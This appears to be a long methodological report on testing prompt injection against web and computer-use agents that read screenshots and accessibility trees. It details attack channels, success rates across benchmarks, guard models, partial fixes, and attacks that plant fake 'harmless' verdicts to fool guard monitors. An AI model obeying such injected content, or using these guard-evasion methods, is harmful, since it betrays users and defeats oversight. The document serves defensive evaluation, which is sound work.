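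The three tests with a hostile screenshot average 40%, and the two without one average 30%. The screenshot has no effect, but it appears to add 10 points because notifications are hostile in two of the first three tests and only one of the other two. In a full factorial design, both groups would average 30%.

*TestifAI* (2026), which presents a testing method for deep learning, likewise notes that earlier uses of covering designs aimed for diverse tests and did not model how combined changes affect behaviour. A second problem is that an attack on an agent may succeed in only one run out of ten, whereas a faulty line of code usually fails every time the same input reaches it. Running each combination once would miss that attack 90% of the time, even though the design had "covered" it.

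Coverage is still useful for finding gaps in existing tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* how to score any test set by the share of combinations it contains, even if it wasn't designed for coverage. Suppose a developer of the shopping agent has tested the clean page, the screenshot alone, the tree alone, and both together, but never a hostile file or notification. Those tests cover 13 of the 24 pairs of settings, or 54%.

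A high score does not prove that the tests find weaknesses. *M$^3$-Test* checks this more directly by running a complete library of combinations and identifying which failures a smaller set would have missed. A tester could do this once on a few tasks, then decide whether the smaller set is good enough for the rest.

### When one injection hides another

Adding a hostile channel can weaken an attack. An obvious message in one channel may make the agent suspicious of everything on the page, so that it resists a message in another channel that would otherwise have fooled it. Software testers call this masking, because one part of a test hides the failure that another part would have caused.

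Suppose a hostile accessibility tree fools the shopping agent in 50% of runs when it is the only hostile channel. The hostile screenshot and the hostile notifications each contain a large fake warning. Either warning makes the agent cautious, and the attack's success rate falls to 5% whatever other channels are hostile. The hostile file has no effect.

In NIST's five tests, every attack then succeeds in 5% of runs. The tree is hostile in three of the tests, but always alongside a hostile screenshot, a hostile notification, or both. A tester who relied on this design would conclude that the agent is nearly safe and miss that an attack through the tree alone would succeed half the time.

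Pairwise coverage fails here because the weakness depends on three channels, appearing only when the tree is hostile and two others are clean. It would have been enough if the screenshot had been the only channel with a conspicuous warning, since a pairwise design must include a test with a hostile tree and a clean screenshot. The even half covers the weakness in the test where the tree and file are hostile, but the test where only the tree is hostile finds it more simply.

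Masking matters only if the attacker can leave out the conspicuous message. For example, a seller could put the instruction in the alternative text and leave it out of the product picture, but a reviewer's words appear on-screen, so the reviewer can't hide an instruction this way.

The nearest published example is probably the fake virus warning in the pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, which worked much less well when the agent also received it as text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) gives more indirect support. It tested two detectors that look for injections in a language model's internal activity, and both were better at picking out failed attacks than successful ones. One of them, J-Lens, scored 0.519 on successful attacks and 0.788 on failed ones, where 0.5 is chance. An attack therefore sometimes shows up in a model's internal activity even though the model doesn't follow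 it. A test with both single-channel conditions can answer the separate question of whether detecting one injection protects an agent from a second.

The clean condition is also necessary. It reveals accidental successes and shows how well the agent works without interference. Huang and colleagues found that their eight agents completed 61.9% of user tasks on clean pages and 44.4% under their strongest attacks. Without the clean figure, a reader could not tell whether the 44.4% reflected the attacks or hard tasks.

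### The design for the shopping agent

A ready-made covering design wouldn't work for the shopping agent, because three of NIST's five tests combine a notification with a hostile tree or file, which the attacker table ruled out. Deleting those three leaves the clean page and the attack through the screenshot, tree and file, which together cover only 12 of the 24 pairs of settings. The tester has to remove impossible pairs before building the design. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a word processor in which text can't be both subscript and superscript.

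After removing the two impossible pairs, 22 remain, and five tests can cover them:

- notification alone
- screenshot and notification
- screenshot and tree
- screenshot and file
- tree and file

To guard against masking, the tester adds the clean page and the three missing single-channel attacks. That makes nine of the ten possible tests. The only one left out is the attack through the screenshot, tree and file, so the tester may as well run all ten.

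Covering designs save more tests when the tester varies more than the channels. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* builds each injection from five components: whether it is a button or a link, the human persuasion principle it uses, the technique for manipulating the model, its location, and whether its wording fits the user's task. If a tester adds six such on/off choices to the four channels, there are 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of settings. A sensible compromise is to run every feasible channel combination and use a covering design to spread the other choices across them. The wording then varies between channel conditions, so measuring a channel's effect still requires separate runs with the wording fixed.

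The tester also needs to specify the form of each joint condition, such as the same message in every channel or one message split across them. If the tester wants to rule out repetition as the explanation for a result, each joint condition also needs an equal-exposure control.

### DTap's comparison with different tasks

DTap's legal tests come close to a two-factor factorial design. One factor is hostile content in the environment, meaning case notes, documents and comments on court decisions. The other is a hostile tool description, which the model reads to learn what a tool does. Chen, Liu and colleagues divided 200 tasks into 67 with only a hostile environment, 67 with only hostile tool descriptions, and 66 with both. Each task has a clean version with the same user instruction.

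Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks and revised each for up to five rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1. The success rates were:

| Mode | Tasks | Attack success rate against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 67 | 64% |
| Tool descriptions only | 67 | 91% |
| Both | 66 | 95% |

Because the attacking model could revise failed attacks, these rates are closer to the chance of finding a working attack than to the chance that one attempt succeeds. The researchers then replayed the finished attacks on other agents. Across all three modes together, the success rate ranged from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 66.2% for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's agent software.

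The groups can still be compared even though they used different tasks. If the researchers assigned modes at random, the tasks would differ between groups only by chance, which ordinary standard errors account for. They say they distributed the modes uniformly, which describes the group sizes but not how they chose the tasks for each group. Under random assignment, the 27-point gap between the two single modes is about four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The 4-point gap between tool descriptions alone and both modes together is about one standard error, too small to show that combining them helped.

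If tasks weren't assigned to modes at random, the mix of goals could greatly affect the comparison. Attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 87.5% of tasks where the goal was to conceal a judge's conflict of interest, and in 41.2% where it was to add threats to a letter. A mode with more conflict-of-interest tasks would look stronger even if it were no more effective.

The same problem affects a broader claim. Chen, Liu and colleagues write that combining injection types often raises success, and cite the rise from 50.1% to 65.6% for GPT-5.2. Across all of DTap's domains, the results were:

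| Agent software and model | Tool only | Environment and tool |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 50.1% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 21.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.8% | 39.6% |

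Six agents were more vulnerable to the combination, but two were much less vulnerable. Masking could explain the two decreases, but so could a difference in tasks. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks and none in the travel domain, so attacks on it would also succeed less often on a harder set of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was generally capable, but outsiders' attacks on it succeeded in 76.6% of legal tasks and in none of the macOS tasks. If the two columns use tasks from different domains, that alone could produce a gap of 24 points.

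A label as broad as "environment" can also group together channels with very different attack success rates, and testing them as one channel gives an average that doesn't accurately describe any of them. Against GPT-5.1, environment-only attacks succeeded in 64% of legal tasks and 18% of finance tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to placement, since the legal attacks used internal notes that look authoritative and the finance attacks used web pages.

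Running the same tasks in every mode would remove these doubts. For the legal tests, it would take 600 attack runs instead of 200, and it would reveal which tasks withstand each mode alone but not both. Other researchers have used matched designs for different questions:

- *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested the same 100 injections, collected from real websites, on every model and in every page format. The models only summarised pages, so the results measure susceptibility to the text and not the behaviour of a full agent.
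- *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) ran the same 20 scenarios while moving the injection from earlier to later tool outputs. It divides successes by all 20 scenarios, so an injection that the agent never reached counts as a failed attack.

The problem in the second case can also affect channel tests. A hostile manual will seem harmless if the agent rarely opens it, so the tester should report both how often each message reached the agent and how often it worked.

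### An attacker that chooses where to strike

The attacker built by Huang and colleagues, also called ANGLER, chooses among attack types as the test proceeds, using one type per run. It can place content in ordinary page text, a pop-up, a banner beside the task, or an advertisement, or it can add text to the user's instruction. The agents read a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and a visible pop-up normally appears in both, so ANGLER mainly varies what carries the attack rather than which channel the agent reads it through.

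ANGLER begins with a coverage stage, in which it tries every feasible pairing of a task template and an attack type until each has had a set number of runs. This keeps a few lucky early successes from steering the whole search toward one type. It then proposes variations on earlier attacks and uses its records to pick the ones that seem most likely to succeed.

With 100 runs per website for each of eight models, ANGLER averaged a 20.4% success rate, compared with 15.2% for an attacker that chose at random from the feasible options. The advantage was large for GPT-4o (41.2% against 25.4%) but uncertain for some other models. For Qwen3-VL, ANGLER's reported 14.6% was the highest of three repeats. The mean of those repeats was 12.6%, and the random attacker scored 11.6%.

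The best place to attack varied between models. These are ANGLER's success rates by surface:

| Model | Page text | Pop-up | Banner | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 42.3% | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | 8.0% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 6.3% | 18.6% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 15.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
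| GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each surface was the most successful against at least one model, so testing only one surface chosen in advance would have underestimated how vulnerable some agents were. The table is less reliable as a ranking, because an adaptive attacker doesn't divide its runs equally among the surfaces. The GLM-4.6V-Flash agent clicked the planted link in page text in 69.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 15.4%. Those percentages are consistent with 9 and 2 runs out of only 13, though the total could also be a multiple of 13.

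The overall averages also combine attackers that a threat model would separate. ANGLER succeeded in 9.7% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol, but attacks through any one page surface succeeded in at most 0.5%. Nearly all the successes came from adding text to the user's instruction, which worked in 32.5% of runs. For a shopping agent whose user is trusted, the procedure above excludes that attack before testing starts. In the remaining results, the agent almost always resisted hostile pages.

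ANGLER's search is a good way to find strong attacks for each surface. To compare the surfaces fairly, a tester would then run the best attack found for each one on the same tasks, an equal number of times, targeting the screenshot alone, the tree alone, and both together.

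## Measuring a fix that protects one channel

A partial fix is a defence that inspects, filters or hardens only some of the agent's observation channels. Many existing defences are partial. *SnapGuard* (2026) notes that most defences against prompt injection work on text, and presents a detector for agents that read screenshots. According to *WARD*, that detector misses attacks that exist only in the HTML. Pictionary, the defence in *Render Before Reading*, converts text and leaves existing images unchanged. If the shopping agent reads an accessibility tree and a screenshot, each of these defences covers about half of what the agent observes.

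Whether a fix protects one channel or both can depend on where it is applied. A filter that deletes a hostile element from the DOM before the browser draws the page removes it from both the tree and the screenshot. If the filter instead edits only the tree sent to the model, the hostile text remains in the screenshot.

How well a fix protects the agent also depends on what it does when it detects an attack. Some guard models block the whole page, so detecting hostile text also keeps the agent from seeing a hostile picture beside it. A filter that removes only the hostile text still lets the agent see the picture.

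### Four measures and two costs

Let S be the attack success rate without the fix and S′ the rate with it. Suppose the fix protects channel A, and the agent also reads channel B:

- change on the protected channel = S(A) − S′(A)
- change on the other channel = S(B) − S′(B)
- change under joint attack = S(A and B) − S′(A and B)
- residual attack success = the highest S′ among the attacks still available to the attacker

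A developer who builds a text filter will usually test it on text attacks, which measures the change only on the protected channel. If the filter doesn't touch another channel, the change on that channel should be close to zero. A clear change there means the filter has a side effect on the agent or the results vary more between runs than the tester assumed.

Residual attack success depends on who is attacking. An advertiser whose ad is missing from the tree can use only the screenshot, while a seller can use either channel or both. The tester should therefore calculate residual attack success separately for each attacker in the threat model.

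A fix that blocked every page would score perfectly on all four measures, so the tester also has to measure the false-alarm rate and lost task completion on clean pages. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages or steps that the fix flags. Lost task completion is the drop in the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes.

The same false-alarm rate can affect more tasks when counted per step than when counted per task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on an agent that read one Markdown page per task. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and task completion fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, so nearly every false alarm made a task fail. Longer tasks give a guard more chances to be wrong. *WARD* reports that a competing guard, WebAgentGuard-8b, flagged 13.12% of the harmless steps taken by a GPT-4o agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on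 copies of websites. Tasks there took about nine steps, so if false alarms were independent across steps, almost three-quarters of the tasks would have had at least one.

The same guard reduced that agent's task completion by 7.88%. This figure matches 64 tasks out of 812, so it is a share of all tasks, including those the agent would have failed anyway. If the agent could complete 40% of the tasks without the guard, the guard would have cut the number it completed by about a fifth. A report should therefore give completion rates with and without the fix, not only the difference.

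### The eight-cell test

The test has eight cells, one for each combination of three on/off choices: whether channel A is hostile, whether channel B is hostile, and whether the fix is active.

| Hostile content | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal task completion | False alarms and lost completion |
| A | Danger from A alone | Protection on A |
| B | Danger from B alone | Side effects on B |
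| A and B | Danger from the joint attack | Protection on A when B is hostile too |

As in the four-condition test, each case should be identical in every cell apart from these choices. With 100 cases and three runs per cell, the test takes 2,400 runs.

It takes less work to save the pages from runs without the fix and check which of them the guard would have flagged. This measures detection but not what the agent does after an alarm. In the test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a notice replaced each flagged page and the agent continued its task. Some attacks still succeeded, including ones meant to disrupt the task.

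A detection rate can also overstate the protection because it counts every hostile page equally, although most of those pages would not have fooled the agent. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections. If the blocked pages had been a random selection, attack success should have fallen by about 95%, but it fell by 66%, from 4.00% to 1.37% (from 41 successes to 14 in 1,024 tasks). The attacks that could fool the agent may have been harder than average to detect. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, the guard reduced attack success by only 10%, from 93.55% to 84.18%.

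For each run, the tester should record whether the attacker achieved the goal, whether the agent completed the user's task, and whether the fix raised an alarm. None of these results can be inferred from another. In the same experiment, the guarded agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the application.

The alarm record is especially useful when only channel B is hostile. A guard that reads only channel A then receives clean input, so it should raise alarms at the same rate as on clean pages. If it seems to detect attacks, the tester should look for a leak between the channels or a high false-alarm rate.

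### An invented example

Suppose the shopping agent reads a tree and a screenshot, and a developer adds a filter that removes suspicious passages from the tree. The figures in this example are invented.

| Hostile content | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Text | 60% | 5% |
| Picture | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 75% | 40% |

The developer could truthfully report that the filter stops 92% of text attacks, since it cut their success rate from 60% to 5%. For an attacker who can use both channels, the success rate of the best available attack fell by only 47%, from 75% to 40%. The filter does not reduce the success rate of an attacker who can use only pictures.

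The reported reduction can be anywhere from zero to 92%, depending on the choice of test cases. A test set of only text attacks gives 92%, and one of only picture attacks gives zero. With equal numbers of all three attacks, the average falls from 53% to 23%, a reduction of 56%, but none of these averages describes a particular attacker.

With the filter on, the joint attack had a measured rate of 40%, which is higher than all three predictions based on the single-channel rates of 5% and 25%. Those predictions were 25% (the larger single rate), 29% (independence) and 30% (the capped sum). Without the filter, the joint rate of 75% was within the predicted range of 60% to 85%. A developer who skipped the joint test with the filter on would have expected a residual rate of 25% to 30%.

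The alarm record helps explain such an excess. If the hostile text was identical in the text-only and joint cells, a filter that checks only text should have removed the same passages in both, so the agent must be combining the remaining text with the picture. If the joint attack used different wording, such as half of a split message, the filter may have found nothing suspicious to remove.

A guard that blocks the whole page can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose it cuts the joint attack's success rate from 75% to 8% because it detects the attack from its text, while picture-only attacks still succeed 25% of the time. The joint attack is now 89% less successful, but a seller can leave out the text, so residual attack success for a seller is 25%. A reviewer's on-screen words always enter the tree as well, so residual attack success for a reviewer is 8%, unless writing off-screen works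 better.

### WARD and the guards it was compared with

*WARD*, from May 2026, offers the broadest published comparison of guards across channels. Its guard model, also called WARD, receives the user's task, text extracted from the HTML, and the screenshot. It decides whether the page is malicious and names the location of the attack as the HTML, the screenshot, both or neither. The researchers trained versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters on about 177,000 pages, with attacks in all three locations. They then compared WARD with 25 other models on their own test set and on four outside collections of attacks:

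- EIA, in which a form planted in the HTML asks for the user's personal data
- the pop-ups of Zhang, Yu and Yang, placed only in the screenshot
- VPI-Bench, with hostile content in the screenshot or in both channels
- WASP, with hostile posts on copies of Reddit and GitLab that appear in both channels

Each figure below is recall, the share of attacked pages that the guard flagged:

| Guard | Reads | EIA | Pop-ups | VPI-Bench | WASP |
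|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | HTML | 94.77% | 0% | 0% | 66.67% |
| PromptArmor | Text | 99.01% | 87.92% | 7.52% | 98.81% |
| SuperAgent-Guard-1.7b | Text | 19.38% | 0% | 23.53% | 59.52% |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | HTML and screenshot | 84.72% | 76.14% | 78.10% | 58.33% |
| WARD-2B | HTML and screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested BrowseSafe, an earlier detector than BrowseSafe-Guard, only on EIA, which uses the channel BrowseSafe protects, would wrongly conclude that it catches nearly all attacks. It caught none of the pop-up attacks, and could not have, because the hostile message never reached its input.

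Text-only input does not fully explain BrowseSafe's zero on VPI-Bench. SuperAgent-Guard-1.7b also reads only text, yet it caught 23.53% of those attacks. Its false-alarm rate on WARD's test set was only about 4%, so it was probably responding to hostile text on some of the pages. BrowseSafe missed those pages too. It seems to have received some of the attacks as text and failed to flag them, and adding a screenshot reader would not fix that failure.

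PromptArmor reads only text but scored much higher on the pop-ups, flagging 87.92% of the attacked pages. It also flagged about 88% of the clean pages, so it could not tell the two groups apart. That rate follows from its precision of 49.87% and the equal numbers of clean and attacked pages. WARD's versions of EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP contain no clean pages, so nobody can tell how much of PromptArmor's 99% on EIA also comes from flagging nearly every page. BrowseSafe's score on EIA is easier to believe, because it raised no false alarms on WARD's own test set.

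Readers cannot tell from the names of these collections which channels they test. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the pop-up attack by editing the website's code, so the words reach the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. A text-only guard could catch every attack in this version, even though it must score zero on the version where the words appear only in the screenshot. *WAInjectBench* also lists EIA as an attack that can contaminate the screenshot, while *WARD* lists it as HTML only.

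WebAgentGuard-8b reads both channels but still missed more than 40% of the attacks in WASP. Training a guard on only one kind of carrier can also leave gaps. The WARD researchers trained one version of their smaller guard only on content placed over existing pages, such as banners and pop-ups, and another only on content that users write, such as messages and posts. The first caught all the pop-up attacks but only 76.47% of those in VPI-Bench, while the second caught 99.35% of those in VPI-Bench but only 81.17% of the pop-up attacks. A version trained on both kinds caught at least 98% of each.

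A guard that reads every channel may still miss some attacks. *WARD* acknowledges that its guard may fail when an attacker changes pixels imperceptibly instead of displaying an instruction. It describes such attacks as less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one. The researchers keep the page's text and tag names for the guard's text input, but this step may drop link addresses. If it does, the guard cannot check where the shop's "Continue" button leads.

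### From detection to attack success

The WARD researchers also ran their guard alongside two working agents on VPI-Bench. These tests measured attack success, averaged here over five platforms:

| Defence | Computer-use agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.70% | 76.98% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 33.02% | 74.98% |
| GPT-4o as a guard | 13.64% | 23.94% |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | 5.34% | 3.32% |
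| WARD, either size | 0% | 0% |

WebAgentGuard-8b missed 22% of the attacks in VPI-Bench in the detection test, but it reduced attack success by 84% for one agent and 96% for the other. A missed attack harms the user only if the agent follows it, and a guard that inspects every step may have another chance to catch it. The detection rate understated the protection here but overstated it in the BrowseSafe-Guard experiment.

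These results fill only part of the eight-cell table because they combine screenshot attacks with attacks on both channels and include no HTML-only attacks. For WARD, the omission makes little difference because the rate was zero throughout. The attacks that still succeed against WebAgentGuard-8b could come mainly from one channel, and the average would not show this.

WARD also rarely disrupted harmless work. With three different models running the WebArena agent, it flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of harmless steps and lost at most 0.38% of tasks. It took about 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per page, less than any of the agents it accompanied, so it could finish before the agent chose its next action. WebAgentGuard took between 8.8 and 10 seconds. If an agent waits for a slow guard before clicking, the page has more time to change after both have looked at it.

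A developer could instead close the gap by combining two single-channel detectors and stopping whenever either raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate of the pair is at least the larger of the two rates and at most their sum. The detectors of Chen, Zhang and colleagues have false-alarm rates of 1.35% on HTML and 6.08% on screenshots, so the combined rate would be between 6.08% and 7.43%. Most of the false alarms would come from the screenshot detector. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise found that combining detectors caught more attacks but slightly increased false alarms.

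The pair also has to match the format the agent reads. The text detector of Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave false alarms on 7.40% of clean pages in Markdown and 5.77% of accessibility trees, so its false-alarm rate on HTML doesn't predict the rate for an agent that reads either of these. Coverage also changed with the format. When models read Markdown, their detection rates were 13.69 to 15.91 percentage points lower for three types of attack, including false claims about the agent's role, but only 4.17 points lower for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

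### Messages aimed at the guard

A guard model also reads the attacker's content, so the attacker can include text meant to stop it from raising an alarm. The WARD paper tests this by taking pages that already contain an attack and adding text that imitates a harmless verdict in the guard's own output format. The added text goes in the HTML, the screenshot or both, while the original attack on the agent stays where it was. The columns below therefore show the location of the text aimed at the guard, which may differ from the location of the attack on the agent.

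| Guard | Test set | HTML | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B before targeted training | VPI-Bench | 51.31% | 46.41% | 17.32% |
| WARD-2B before targeted training | WARD's own | 95.40% | 96.67% | 88.67% |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | VPI-Bench | 51.31% | 65.36% | 50.98% |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | WARD's own | 22.93% | 67.67% | 76.13% |
| WARD-2B after targeted training | All five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

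Before the researchers added the false verdicts, this version of WARD-2B detected every attack on VPI-Bench. A false verdict in either channel alone made it miss about half of them, and false verdicts in both made it miss 82.68%. If their effects had been independent, it would have missed 76%. Testing either channel alone would have revealed a serious weakness but greatly understated its size.

Using both channels did not always help the attacker. On WARD's own test set, WebAgentGuard-8b detected 22.93% of attacks when the false verdict was only in the HTML, but 76.13% when it was in both channels. The visible copy may have alerted the guard, but WARD did not test any explanation.

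With 1,500 attacked pages per condition, chance can't explain a difference of 53 points, though a copying error might. In the same row of the paper's results, WebAgentGuard-8b scores 37.58% on WASP. No whole number of WASP's 84 pages gives that percentage, but 115 of VPI-Bench's 306 pages does. One misplaced number doesn't show that the others are wrong, but someone should rerun this guard before drawing conclusions from the reversal.

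Testing four guards without the targeted training on all five test sets gives 20 comparisons. Addressing the guard in both channels made attacks hardest to detect in 11, easiest in two, and in between in seven. WARD-2B accounts for five of the 11. A tester who wants the best attack on a guard therefore has to try each channel separately as well as both together.

For the targeted training, the researchers added false verdicts to 10,500 malicious examples, a third in each location, and mixed these with 10,500 harmless examples. Both sizes of WARD then detected every attack in every condition. The test wording differed from the training wording, so the guard had learned more than a list of phrases.

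However, the guard could have reached a perfect score by learning that any text declaring a page harmless is a sign of attack, since the added text appeared on malicious examples. That rule would give 100% recall even if the guard missed the original attack, and it would raise false alarms on honest pages that describe a security check. Testing the guard with the false verdict on an otherwise clean page, and with an ordinary statement that a page is safe, would check whether it learned this rule. Attackers who revise their messages after each failure are an even harder test, and WARD let some of their attacks through.

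### When hardening one channel weakens another

Unlike an external filter, training changes the agent's model, so training an agent to resist hostile text may also change how it responds to hostile pictures. The evidence that protecting one channel this way can weaken another comes from research on self-driving cars.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied systems that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They built one system that merged the two inputs at the start and another that processed them separately before merging. Both were initially more accurate than single-sensor systems and better at withstanding an attack on one sensor.

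The researchers then applied adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. During training they attacked only the camera image, only the LiDAR data, or both, and then they tested the systems against attacks on each sensor. Training against attacks on the whole camera image greatly reduced accuracy under LiDAR attacks. Training against LiDAR attacks usually reduced accuracy under camera attacks, but less severely. Wang, Wu and colleagues call these effects cross-channel externalities.

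The one exception was the system that merged its inputs late, which did not show this harm when the training attacks changed only the LiDAR points on cars. Training on attacks limited to the cars generally did less damage than training on attacks that could alter the whole scene.

The camera training also often failed to protect against camera attacks. It made the early-merging system less resistant to most of them, except very strong ones that defeated every system. It reduced that system's accuracy on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200, where 1 is perfect.

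That drop makes the cross-channel result harder to interpret. The system already performed badly without an attack, so some of its poor performance under LiDAR attacks must reflect general damage. It may have learned to rely on LiDAR, which was always clean during camera training. Wang, Wu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the systems became overcautious and drew boxes far too large around cars. Comparing how much accuracy each system lost between clean and attacked LiDAR would help show whether the training created a new weakness or made the detector worse in general. The main tests also used only 202 scenes, although a second dataset gave consistent results.

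Training on both sensors together removed much of the harm but improved resistance only slightly. Every system trained this way still did worse than the original against LiDAR attacks limited to cars. DMAST, which trains a web agent on both channels, did better at reducing joint attacks, but its results cannot show whether training on one channel would have weakened the other.

More recent work suggests that the effect of a fix depends on which channel the system relies on. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Moderate changes to the camera image caused severe losses, while radar changes mattered less because the systems already filtered out doubtful radar readings or gave them little weight. Strengthening the radar channel of such a system would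 do little about its main weakness, the camera channel.

None of these driving systems followed written instructions, so their results don't show that agents have the same effect, but they are a reason to check. In the eight-cell test, the effect would appear as a higher success rate for picture attacks after training against text attacks. If that rate rose from 25% to 45% in the invented example, residual attack success would be at least 45% for anyone able to attack through pictures alone, however well the training worked on text.

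### A guarantee that covers both channels

Tests can find only the attacks that somebody tries. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents one for models that take several kinds of input, and it covers attackers who can alter all of the inputs at once.

MMCert works by random sampling. It keeps a small random part of each input, asks the model for an answer, repeats this many times, and takes the most common answer. If the attacker has changed only a few elements, most samples will contain none of them. For an input with n elements, of which the attacker changes r and the defence keeps k, the chance that a sample contains no changed element is:

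C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Because MMCert samples each input separately, multiplying these chances gives the probability, q, that a whole sample is clean. Apart from small corrections for rounding, the answer is certain to stay the same if:

share of samples giving the top answer − share giving the runner-up ≥ 2(1 − q)

The factor of two is needed because each contaminated sample could move a vote from the top answer to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by two votes. The method also allows for error in estimating both shares from a limited number of samples.

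In one test, the model had to recognise the emotions of people speaking in videos. Each video had 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample kept five image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, 68% of samples have clean images and 90% have clean sound, so q is about 61%. The top answer then needs a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert could still guarantee a correct answer for more than 40% of the test videos, while the earlier method, which sampled from images and sound as a single pool, could guarantee none. With ten changed frames of each kind, the required lead rises to 93 points, and MMCert could not guarantee any correct answers either.

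Wang, Fu and colleagues also varied how much of each input the defence kept. When the attacker could change more of one input, keeping less of that input and more of the other gave better guarantees. The best way to divide protection between channels, like residual attack success, therefore depends on what the attacker can change.

MMCert does not carry over easily to computer-use agents. Its other test was finding the road surface in driving scenes, and both tasks can still be done when most of the input is removed. An agent that saw a random 5% of the screen could hardly find the right button. The guarantee also holds only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change. A platform can restrict the length of a review, but the owner of a website can rewrite the whole page.

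## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed attack set is a collection of hostile messages that the tester writes in advance and never revises. It makes a partial fix look more effective than it is, because a real attacker whose message fails can try something else. If the developer of the shopping agent filters the accessibility tree, an attacker can move the message into a picture, which the filter doesn't process, or keep it in the text and reword it until it gets past the filter.

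The eight-cell test already covers moving an attack from text to a picture. Testing rewording requires an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. In the invented example, the filter cut the success rate of text attacks from 60% to 5%. If ten rounds of rewording brought the rate back to 50%, the developer's 92% reduction would apply only to the messages in the original test set.

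He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model that reads only text. Averaged over the defences they tried, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The choice of cases probably explains part of the rise, so a fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cases.

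### Knowledge, budget and attempts

Attackers differ in what they know. Some know only the website and guess what users will ask for, while a few have the model's weights and can calculate which changes will fool it. In most tests, the attacker can run the defended agent but can't inspect its internals. Each run may return only a yes or no, an alarm with an explanation, or the agent's written reasoning. A tester should normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once somebody reveals how it works.

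The query budget is the number of times the attacker may run the defended agent. Success within k attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, it would be:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with p = 5% would then succeed in 40% of cases within ten attempts and in 99% within 100.

This formula can't replace a measurement, because real attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% at the eighth. Evidently, attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, and a single-attempt rate doesn't show how many scenarios are of each kind.

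### Equal effort in every channel condition

Suppose text attacks and picture attacks each have a 5% chance of success per attempt. A tester with a good tool for rewriting text makes ten text attempts but designs only one picture by hand. If the attempts are independent, at least one text attack succeeds in 40% of cases and the picture attack in 5%, although the two channels are equally vulnerable. Differences in effort like this may explain some of the disagreements between published studies. In the document experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, most of one model's gap between text and images disappeared when the attacker could try eight wordings instead of one.

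The tester should therefore use the same attacking model, the same feedback and the same number of runs against the agent in the text-only, picture-only and joint conditions. The tester should also run the same search against the agent without the fix. Otherwise the attack on the defended agent will be better tuned than the attack on the undefended one, and the fix will look less effective than it is.

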